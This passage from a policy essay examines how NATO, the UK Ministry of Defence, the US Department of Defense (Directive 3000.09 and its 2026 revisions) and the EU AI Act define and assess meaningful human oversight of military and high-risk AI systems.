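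Dstl was not alone in finding the threshold difficult. Boardman and McNeish's paper appeared in the proceedings of a NATO symposium on information warfare, and the NATO Science and Technology Organization called for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control in its summary of that symposium. So five years after Boardman and Butcher's paper, NATO researchers still thought the field lacked good ways to measure the dimensions.

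### What HFM-330 finally reported

The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025) opens by sorting control by when people exercise it (live or prior), who exercises it (one person or many) and what they act on (direct or indirect control). The report covers AI from older planning algorithms to generative models, and its scenarios include an armed ground robot. NATO released this final report on 14 January 2026.

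According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group concluded that meaningful human control is part of a complex arrangement of people, organisations and technology, and cannot be treated as a single feature of a machine. Maintaining it takes attention throughout a system's life. The report gives 17 possible methods. According to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector, these include design guidelines, measures of situational awareness and organisational training. The group found no universal solution, but hopes the methods will form a basis for research into practical solutions.

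The conclusion about the whole life of a system has some merit. The engineers choose what the officer sees before the boats appear, and a bad display can take away most of the officer's control before the ship leaves port. Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello's argument that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because it does not assume that an operator who can intervene will understand what the system is doing.

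Under a definition this wide, a system could qualify because of the work of its designers, trainers and lawyers, even if the officer using it has only four seconds to decide. The definition therefore needs a firm rule about what must remain with the person who uses the weapon. The HFM-330 template could include such a rule in its brackets, but only if projects are forbidden to enter a very low number.

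The report also uses a "holistic bowtie model", which connects people and machines with organisations, societies, the Earth and space. The model had already appeared in an academic book chapter by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. Boardman, van Diggelen and the American researcher Mark Draper, all members of HFM-330, co-wrote the chapter with academics from Delft University of Technology and others. Because some of the same people write for both the defence laboratories and the universities on this subject, the academic literature is not a fully independent check on the laboratories' definition.

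### From research to British policy

The ministry sponsored the research, but Boardman and McNeish state in a disclaimer that readers should not take the paper's content as the ministry's views or assume that it reflects "any current or future UK MOD policy". Dstl's definition is therefore not binding unless a ministry adopts it or a project writes it into a contract.

The ministry's June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposed systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". It said the level of control would vary with the context and the system, but "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes is essential". The policy did not set a numerical threshold for control or judgement.

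*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936), issued by the UK Ministry of Defence in November 2024, gives detailed instructions for carrying out that policy. Its aim is meaningful human control, achieved through context-appropriate human involvement. For every agreed context of use, a project must explain where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. If the context changes, the project must review both. Moving the warship from the open ocean to a strait full of fishing boats would presumably count as a change.

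JSP 936 comes close to the six dimensions and the draft requirements in places, but does not reproduce them. Projects must identify what users need, write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria and involve users in testing. They must also analyse how they divide functions between people and AI, and make sure that people remain in control of the system's effects. A team could use the HFM-330 template for this, but it could also use something else. The ministry's existing human factors standard doesn't specifically address AI, according to a footnote in JSP 936.

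The ministry is less strict than its scientists about explaining a system's recommendations. The dimension of system understanding includes the reasons behind those recommendations, but JSP 936 accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms that people can follow. It continues: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testing then has to make up for the missing explanation. That may be sensible for a system that has been through thousands of trials, but it helps the officer less with the particular boat on the screen, which may be an unusual case that the trials did not include.

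The publication also offers a rough threshold for performance, though not for human control. Where AI replaces a human decision, the people assuring it may argue that the risk is no greater than before. Suppose that officers without the system misidentify one boat in fifty. A system that does no worse could meet this standard even if the officer who approves its targets contributes nothing. The ministry needs its separate demand for human control because outcomes can be good even when the overseer has stopped checking the system's decisions.

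### Who assesses, approves and accepts the risk

Each of the ministry's main branches, such as the Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have appropriate ethical assurance. Senior leaders in charge of a system must review its ethical risks with advice from qualified people. The "risk owner" judges whether the evidence is adequate. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's responsible officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

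The approval that a project needs depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The branch concerned, which may delegate the decision |

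The rating is based on *residual* risk, the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. This can be a problem when one of the controls is a person. Suppose the warship's system would be rated severe if it fired without approval. The project team adds the officer as a control, assumes that the officer will catch most mistakes, and lowers the rating to moderate. The decision then moves from the second permanent secretary to the Navy. If the officer's control is only nominal, the rating is too low, and the senior official who might have noticed the mistake is no longer making the decision.

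The ministry has some protection against this. It gives special attention to AI with "kinetic effects", essentially weapons. Such projects must go to its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit where the ethical risk warrants top-level ownership. This wording could cover all weapons or only those with a high risk rating, and the problem remains if it covers only those with a high rating. Each branch must also give the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit.

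Independent scrutiny is weaker. JSP 936 recommends but does not require an ethics manager and an independent ethics assurance mechanism for large or ethically risky projects. The ethics manager may hold another job in the same organisation if they can show enough competence and independence. Every step from assessment to approval takes place within the ministry or under its ministers. Dstl has no named role in this process, so the scientists who worked out what human control involves need not be consulted on whether a particular system provides it.

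JSP 936 also lets projects tailor requirements they cannot meet, if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes the publication as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that fell short were to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

This flexibility has limits. Context-appropriate human involvement must always be present, according to another footnote. If a system poses unacceptable ethical risks, the people responsible must halt its development or use until they can manage those risks, and if the problems of assurance are too great, they must not adopt AI at all. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but considers it "much more likely" that a given concept could be delivered responsibly, with changes if necessary. An assessor who expects this will tend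 to ask how to make a system acceptable before asking whether to reject it.

### What "context-appropriate" rules out

UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations and campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, and other critics object that "context-appropriate" can mean almost anything. The older phrase, "meaningful human control", has drawn a similar objection. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, considers it a problematic tool for policy and law because it is ambiguous and has no unifying theory.

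*Proceed with Caution*, a 2023 House of Lords committee report on AI in weapon systems, found that the ministry had not met its aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". It also urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, without which Parliament can hardly tell which systems a promise of human control covers. The government declined. The ministry has responded to demands for a firmer standard by saying that no single rule fits all systems.

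In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the committee, Enemark pointed out that a weapon containing AI is not necessarily autonomous. AI may perform one, several or all of its functions, and people do any that remain. A rule that an officer must approve every shot would be easy to meet for a weapon that uses AI only to sharpen an image, but would make a missile defence system useless.

However, the ministry could accept all this, including that no single rule fits every weapon, and still set different numerical minimums for different kinds of weapon. It might have one for defending ships against missiles and another for weapons that search for people.

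Secrecy is a better reason for not publishing some of the numbers. An enemy who knew that the warship's officer needed 30 seconds for each boat would know how many boats to send. But the ministry could publish the criteria, the testing method and the title of whoever approves exceptions without revealing those numbers, and it could show the numbers to outside reviewers with security clearance.

JSP 936, published eleven months after the Lords report, answers part of the criticism. It requires each project to record where human involvement occurs and who is accountable, so a project can no longer just assert that its human involvement suits the context. UNA-UK's objection still applies to the amount of involvement. Two projects could fill in the same form, one allowing its officers four seconds and the other forty, and both could call the result appropriate. An outsider would struggle to find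 this out because the ministry shared its early risk guidance and its assurance questions only internally. JSP 936 provides for a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

The ministry takes outside advice through its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the second permanent secretary chairs and which includes people from universities, industry and civil society. The panel advised on the principles in the 2022 policy, but it has no power to approve or reject a system, and the paragraphs on approval in JSP 936 give it no role. The Lords committee wanted the ministry to widen the panel's remit to the practical use of AI in weapons and to publish its membership, agendas and minutes.

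## Who decides what "appropriate human judgment" means in US weapons?

In November 2012, almost ten years before Britain published the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase. Its glossary defines 17 terms, including "operator" and "failure", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment".

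American officials deliberately left the phrase open. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government white paper, which called "appropriate" a flexible term because "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. Since the department does not quantify human judgment, much depends on which weapons undergo a special review and who conducts it.

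### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*, meaning an operator can halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

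Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sit in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the one before fielding. Four kinds of weapon skip these reviews and go through the department's ordinary approval process:

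- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that target objects to protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against objects.

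The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted automatic defence only for crewed bases and vehicles. The navy no longer has to ask the three officials before fielding a gun that fires by itself to defend an uncrewed boat, as long as an operator can intervene.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) uses a hypothetical case to illustrate the border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A brigade sends a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that its reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have travelled ten kilometres in that time, so drones looking for the whole formation might have to search more than 300 square kilometres.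 If the drones are still pursuing the group that the operator selected, the swarm is semi-autonomous and exempt from review. If they are choosing new targets, it is autonomous, and the three officials should have reviewed it.

Under the directive, neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific target group, so a weapon that seeks out any tank in the area is autonomous. This partly answers Just Security's complaint that the department has not explained how narrowly an operator must define a target group. But the definition doesn't cover a group that breaks up after the operator has selected it.

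A project team that is unsure whether its weapon needs senior approval can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which the department set up in 2023. The group also supports the three officials in their reviews. Its members represent the under secretaries, the department's lawyers, its AI office, its operational testers and the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, so scientists and humanitarian lawyers from outside the government cannot join.

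### What the tests must show

The reviewers work through seven checks before development and seven before fielding. The closest to a test of human oversight is a pre-fielding check that the weapon's interface, training and doctrine have been demonstrated to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgement. None of the fourteen checks covers how often trained operators stop a wrong engagement.

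The directive's requirements for the weapon itself are more specific. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. If it uses AI, testers must confirm that the department can reprogram it quickly, and significant software changes after the initial operational tests lead to more testing.

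The 2012 version stated that testing would "ensure" these things. "Sufficient confidence" is more accurate, since no trial can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but someone must decide how much confidence is sufficient. If it meant 95% confidence in an error rate below one in a hundred, testers would again need about 300 faultless trials. The department might pay for that many trials of a cheap drone, but probably not of an expensive missile.

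The directive's definition of minimising failure doesn't settle what "appropriate" means either. It defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not require the lowest possible risk. The qualification makes sense, because a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. It also means that whoever judges what risk is acceptable must weigh the department's own need for the weapon.

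The 2023 version requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. No official has a matching duty to set a minimum for human judgment.

The rules on exceptions became looser in 2023. Both versions of the directive let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. In 2012, the three reviewers had to request the waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Now any one of the officials involved can request it. The waiver clause also no longer excludes the legal review from the waiver, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct one. Breaking Defense reported that the revision expanded the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart but imposed no major new limits.

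### Whether a human must be in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop and an operator-supervised weapon has one on the loop, but the department may also approve a weapon with neither. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to several news reports. It describes human judgment over the use of force as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which is broader than manual control.

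A department official gave a different account in 2026. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the official cited the directive and said that an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous functions. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive's policy section, review checks or definitions.

The official may have been describing practice. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, nor did it find a direct denial from the department. Some weapons that could choose their own targets also have an operator who approves each target. The manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage. Such an arrangement depends on a procedure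 that the user can change, possibly without changing the hardware. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in this way without the necessary approval.

Alternatively, the official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon. On that reading, a soldier who launches a weapon and doesn't monitor it afterward is still in the loop.

Even if a rule required operators to select every target, their control could be nominal. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them and decide when to fire, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. An operator who accepts every suggestion out of habit has still selected the targets, so the weapon remains exempt from senior review.

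The department's 2023 text of the directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover targeting software. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which selects targets and assigns drones to them makes the lethal decision as much as any munition does. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include such software.

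The war in Iran in 2026 made the gap more important. American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. A review of missiles and drones would not have found an outdated label. NOTUS also relays reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people may have worked on them in parallel. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough for control when AI shortens the time available to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

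### The testers and their shrinking office

The three reviewing officials decide what "appropriate" means for a particular weapon, but they rely on others for evidence. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons and evaluates whether the weapons under the office's oversight have met them. The director also approves test plans for major programmes. The same testing rules apply to other weapons, but the armed service that wants the weapon tests it without this outside check.

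Congress created the director's office in 1983, partly because it distrusted the services' tests of their own weapons. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational tests and the director has reported on them. The director can therefore damage a programme's reputation, but has no vote in the senior review of autonomous weapons.

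These legal protections do not set the number of staff. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous strength, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant work and work not required by law, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The department's next budget request, for 2027, proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

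The stated reason matters for autonomous weapons because the director's general duties over operational testing come from the law, but the specific duties on autonomy come from the directive. If the office keeps only its statutory work, the autonomy duties could be among the easiest to drop.

The department's Chief Digital and AI Officer also supplies guidance on how to test AI in weapons carefully, but now has to speed up adoption as well. In January 2026, the department told the officer to get past "bureaucratic blockers" that had slowed data sharing and software certification, as GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports.

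### 2026: contract terms, a memorandum and a missed deadline

That instruction came from an AI strategy, one of three memoranda the department issued on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). (The department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general, not a special, higher one.

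The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review. Congress should at least hear about such decisions, since the defence act for 2026 requires the department to notify it of any waiver issued under the directive.

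In February the new contract policy led to a dispute with Anthropic, a supplier. During negotiations, Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in doing either but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to change position, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons without putting troops and civilians at risk.

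Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive. It would have barred the use of one model in any fully autonomous weapon, while the directive lets three officials approve such weapons one by one. Testers could check Amodei's argument about reliability by trying the model in realistic conditions, but the dispute was mainly about who sets the limit. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products.

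On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The dispute went to federal court, and many agencies continued to use Claude in some capacity.

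Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. It urged governments meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons to push back. The criticism goes a little further than the evidence, because the department had refused to let a company set limits but its own directive still applied. However, the department can rewrite that directive by itself, and three months later the president told it to do so.

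The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It also required agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

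The president's memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is close to a definition of human oversight, but it doesn't specify that a person must do the monitoring. The memorandum doesn't ask for more or less human judgment, and it uses the phrase "human oversight" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

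The order worried some in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the update would include, and told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By 2 December the department had not published an updated directive, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Congress may learn of a change before the public does, because the department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain its reasons. The June memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the new rules might never become public.

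The department continued to reorganise itself around autonomous weapons. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a direct-reporting manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026) described in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* as the military's twelfth combatant command.

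An internal Pentagon memorandum of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing the commander of the Autonomous Warfare Command and 1 October 2027 for starting initial operations. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memorandum.

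The new command is supposed to build uncrewed weapons rapidly and cheaply, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Under the directive, the armed services design and test their own autonomous weapons and certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement. Special Operations Command, a combatant command with some of the powers of a service, has the same duties. If the department treats the new command the same way, it will be responsible both for fielding these weapons quickly and for certifying that their operators are trained to oversee them.

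### What the Senate would put into law

On 10 June, five days after the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. The table compares the directive with the Arms Control Association's description of the draft.

| Subject | Directive of 2023 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Required only for some exemptions from senior review | Systems must allow human operators to supervise them |
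| Intervention | Operators need clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Systems must include a method to intervene or terminate |
| Fail-safes | Designers must minimise the likelihood and consequences of failure | Fail-safes must enable manual control |
| Information | Operators must get transparent feedback on the system's status | Controllers must get adequate monitoring data |
| Records | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources | Systems must keep records of target-selection data and logic |
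| Incidents | Services must monitor for changes that call for more testing | The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The draft is stricter on several criteria. If the drones in Just Security's example hit a column of farm vehicles, the records would help investigators work out why the software classified them as tanks. Other units could learn about the same fault from the repository. A fail-safe that enables manual control would be harder to provide, because an enemy may be jamming the radio link when the operator needs it.

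The committee's draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS points out, does not detail what that judgment would look like. The Arms Control Association found that the draft largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would ban the use of AI and autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that it would also forbid the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.

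Legislation would still change who controls the rules. The department could no longer drop the senior review by reissuing a directive, and a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not waive it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have a statutory duty to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, though the department is asking for two-thirds less money for the office. None of this is law yet. The Senate's version had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June 2026.

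Other proposals would go further. MeriTalk reports that a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would prohibit lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation, and that one from Adam Schiff would require a designated commander to keep final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. An inspector could check for the authorisation or the commander. Slotkin's bill could also prohibit a strike by a drone that loses contact with its operator as its targets scatter, unless the original order counts as authorisation.

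Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, defends the more flexible approach. He said in 2022 that the directive's fundamental approach "remains sound" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In 2026 he told NOTUS that the drafters had meant the text to adapt to new technology, and that the coming rewrite did not greatly worry him because he trusted the military to put reliability first.

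Commanders have good reason to want reliable weapons, but a reliable weapon can still leave its operator nothing to decide. Horowitz seems to accept this, since in the same interview he recommends legislation to keep people central to decisions about force. Republican senator Mike Rounds argued for flexibility because new inventions can make an AI policy outdated within six months. The president's order for annual reviews weakens that argument. If the department revises the directive every year, it could set minimums for particular kinds of weapon and correct them as the technology changes.

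## Who writes the European standard for human oversight?

A private committee is drafting the European technical standard for human oversight. It will supply the detail for a general duty that EU legislators put into the AI Act of 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, will decide whether the standard has legal effect. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, can rewrite its rule on human judgment by itself.

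The duty is in Article 14 of the Act. It covers *high-risk* systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as tools that screen job applicants or sort emergency calls. Suppose a company sells an ambulance service a system that ranks calls by urgency, and a dispatcher can change the ranking. In the Act's terms, the company is the *provider* and the ambulance service is the *deployer*.

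### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, the company must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the company could reasonably foresee. This is closest to catching errors, one of the three purposes of oversight that Corrêa and colleagues found in the literature. Article 14 does not mention the other two, which are having a person to hold responsible and empathy for the caller.

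It then lists what the company must enable the overseer to do.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | In the ambulance control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The dispatcher knows that the system copes badly with poor phone lines, and notices when it ranks every call as minor |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The dispatcher knows that people tend to accept such rankings too readily |
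| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The dispatcher knows that a low rank is an estimate of urgency and not a diagnosis |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The dispatcher sends an ambulance to a caller whom the system ranked last |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The dispatcher switches the ranking off without losing the calls already waiting |

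Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. A dispatcher could understand the tendency and still accept every ranking the system gives. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German association of electrical engineers, uses stronger wording and lists "prevention of automation bias" as one of the things oversight must ensure.

The company only has to enable all of this "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 does not specify how many calls one dispatcher may handle, how long a check should take or how many wrong rankings may get through.

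Article 14 sets one numerical requirement. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. This doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Governments are the likely users in those fields, so they can exempt their own agencies from the clearest threshold in the article.

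The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend the system if it becomes dangerous. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff.

That division can leave a gap in responsibility. Suppose the company tested its system with dispatchers who handled ten calls an hour, and the ambulance service gives each dispatcher forty. The service has broken Article 26 if the company's instructions set a limit of ten, but if they set no limit, the company can cite its tests and the service can cite its freedom to organise its staff. Closing the gap therefore depends largely on what the standard requires providers to put in their instructions.

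### From request to presumption of conformity

The standard matters because of the *presumption of conformity*. Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In its published answers on AI standards, the Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the system does not conform.

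Providers may show that they comply with the Act without following the standard. But for most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including emergency calls, the provider assesses its own system. A regulator might not examine the dispatcher's role until a patient has died, and would then have to show that a system built to the official standard was still unlawful.

| Step | Who acts | The state's part |
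|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | Chooses the subjects and the deadline, though the standards bodies may refuse |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC | Commission officials attend but do not draft; the Joint Research Centre advises |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies, which collect comments and vote | Public authorities can comment, as companies and charities can |
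| Formal vote, if held | National standards bodies | No separate vote for the Commission |
| Assessment | The Commission | Compares the finished standard with the request and the Act |
| Citation | The Commission | Publishes the reference, which creates the presumption |

JTC 21 dates from June 2021. Its experts come from industry, civil society and academia, and join through their national standards bodies. Several EU officials attend its meetings as "European Counsellors" to spot problems early. The Commission has given CEN and CENELEC several grants for the AI Act standards, and the EU-funded programme StandICT.eu has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 European experts on digital standards. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, its entry for the draft on human oversight, lists three of the programme's fellows, two of them as convenors.

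The European Commission made its first standardisation request in May 2023, before the Act had passed. It replaced that request two years later, after CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. The current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects, and human oversight is the fifth.

The Commission gives two sentences of specific instructions on oversight. The committee must write specifications, and these must "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. The instructions on accuracy are much more detailed. The Commission wants providers to choose, declare and validate accuracy levels, and the standard to offer measurement tools for particular kinds of system where justified. In the general part of the request, the Commission promises specific requirements of this sort for both accuracy and human oversight,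 but the oversight section contains none.

So the private committee was left to decide how much oversight is enough. However, a general rule covering all ten subjects requires standards to include, where applicable, testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", so that others can check the result.

Standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental science. This may slow the use of new research. If a university invents a better test for automation bias, the committee could reasonably wait to include it until practitioners have adopted it.

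The request covers providers' duties but not deployers' duties under Article 26, so even a perfect oversight standard would not create a presumption that the ambulance service had hired enough dispatchers.

### What the Joint Research Centre wanted

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, gave fuller advice on content and has also run an experiment on human overseers. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief by seven authors, notes that the views it expresses are not necessarily the Commission's official position.

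They wanted a standard to set clear requirements for how a provider selects, implements and tests oversight measures, but did not expect it to prescribe the measures for every system. The results should be verifiable, and the standard should define the criteria for testing whether oversight prevents or reduces risks. The tests should involve people where necessary.

This goes well beyond checking that a stop button exists. The company could plant wrong rankings among recorded calls and count how many the dispatchers correct. The JRC did not propose a pass mark for such a test. On risk management, it wanted providers to use suitable "metrics and thresholds" to show that their safeguards work, but did not expect standards to dictate the measures themselves.

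A standard written along these lines would tell the company how to choose and justify a threshold. NATO's HFM-330 group similarly left blanks in its draft requirements for each project to fill in. There the customer sets the number and its own sailors suffer if it is too low, whereas under the AI Act the seller would set it.

The JRC also explained why Europe could not simply adopt existing international standards from ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies. Those standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects individuals. If the system classifies a heart attack as indigestion, the ambulance service risks a complaint and a compensation claim, but the caller may die. A risk assessment that counts only the service's losses could rate the error as tolerable.

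International standards also focus on how an organisation manages itself, whereas the Act regulates products, and a well-run company can still sell a product with a confusing display. When the JRC wrote, many of these standards did not cover modern techniques such as generative AI.

A simpler defect of some documents is that they contain only guidance and recommendations. The JRC pointed out that such documents cannot support a presumption of conformity, because they set no requirements for a system to meet. ISO and IEC have been preparing a document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which the German standards body, DIN, put out for comment until February 2026. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives its title as "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems".

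The JRC also warned against the opposite mistake of writing a long list of abstract requirements. Such a list would burden providers, especially small companies, without telling them what to do.

### The draft standard, prEN 18229-3

The committee first planned to cover human oversight together with logging and transparency, and VDE still described that plan in February 2026. In March, the Serbian standards body ISS (2026) registered a separate project, prEN 18229-3, on transparency and human oversight. By the end of July, when the British standards body BSI released the draft for comment, it covered only human oversight. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

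DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft from €105.20 but publishes the table of contents for free (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The headings show which subjects the draft covers and how much space each gets, but not how strict the requirements are.

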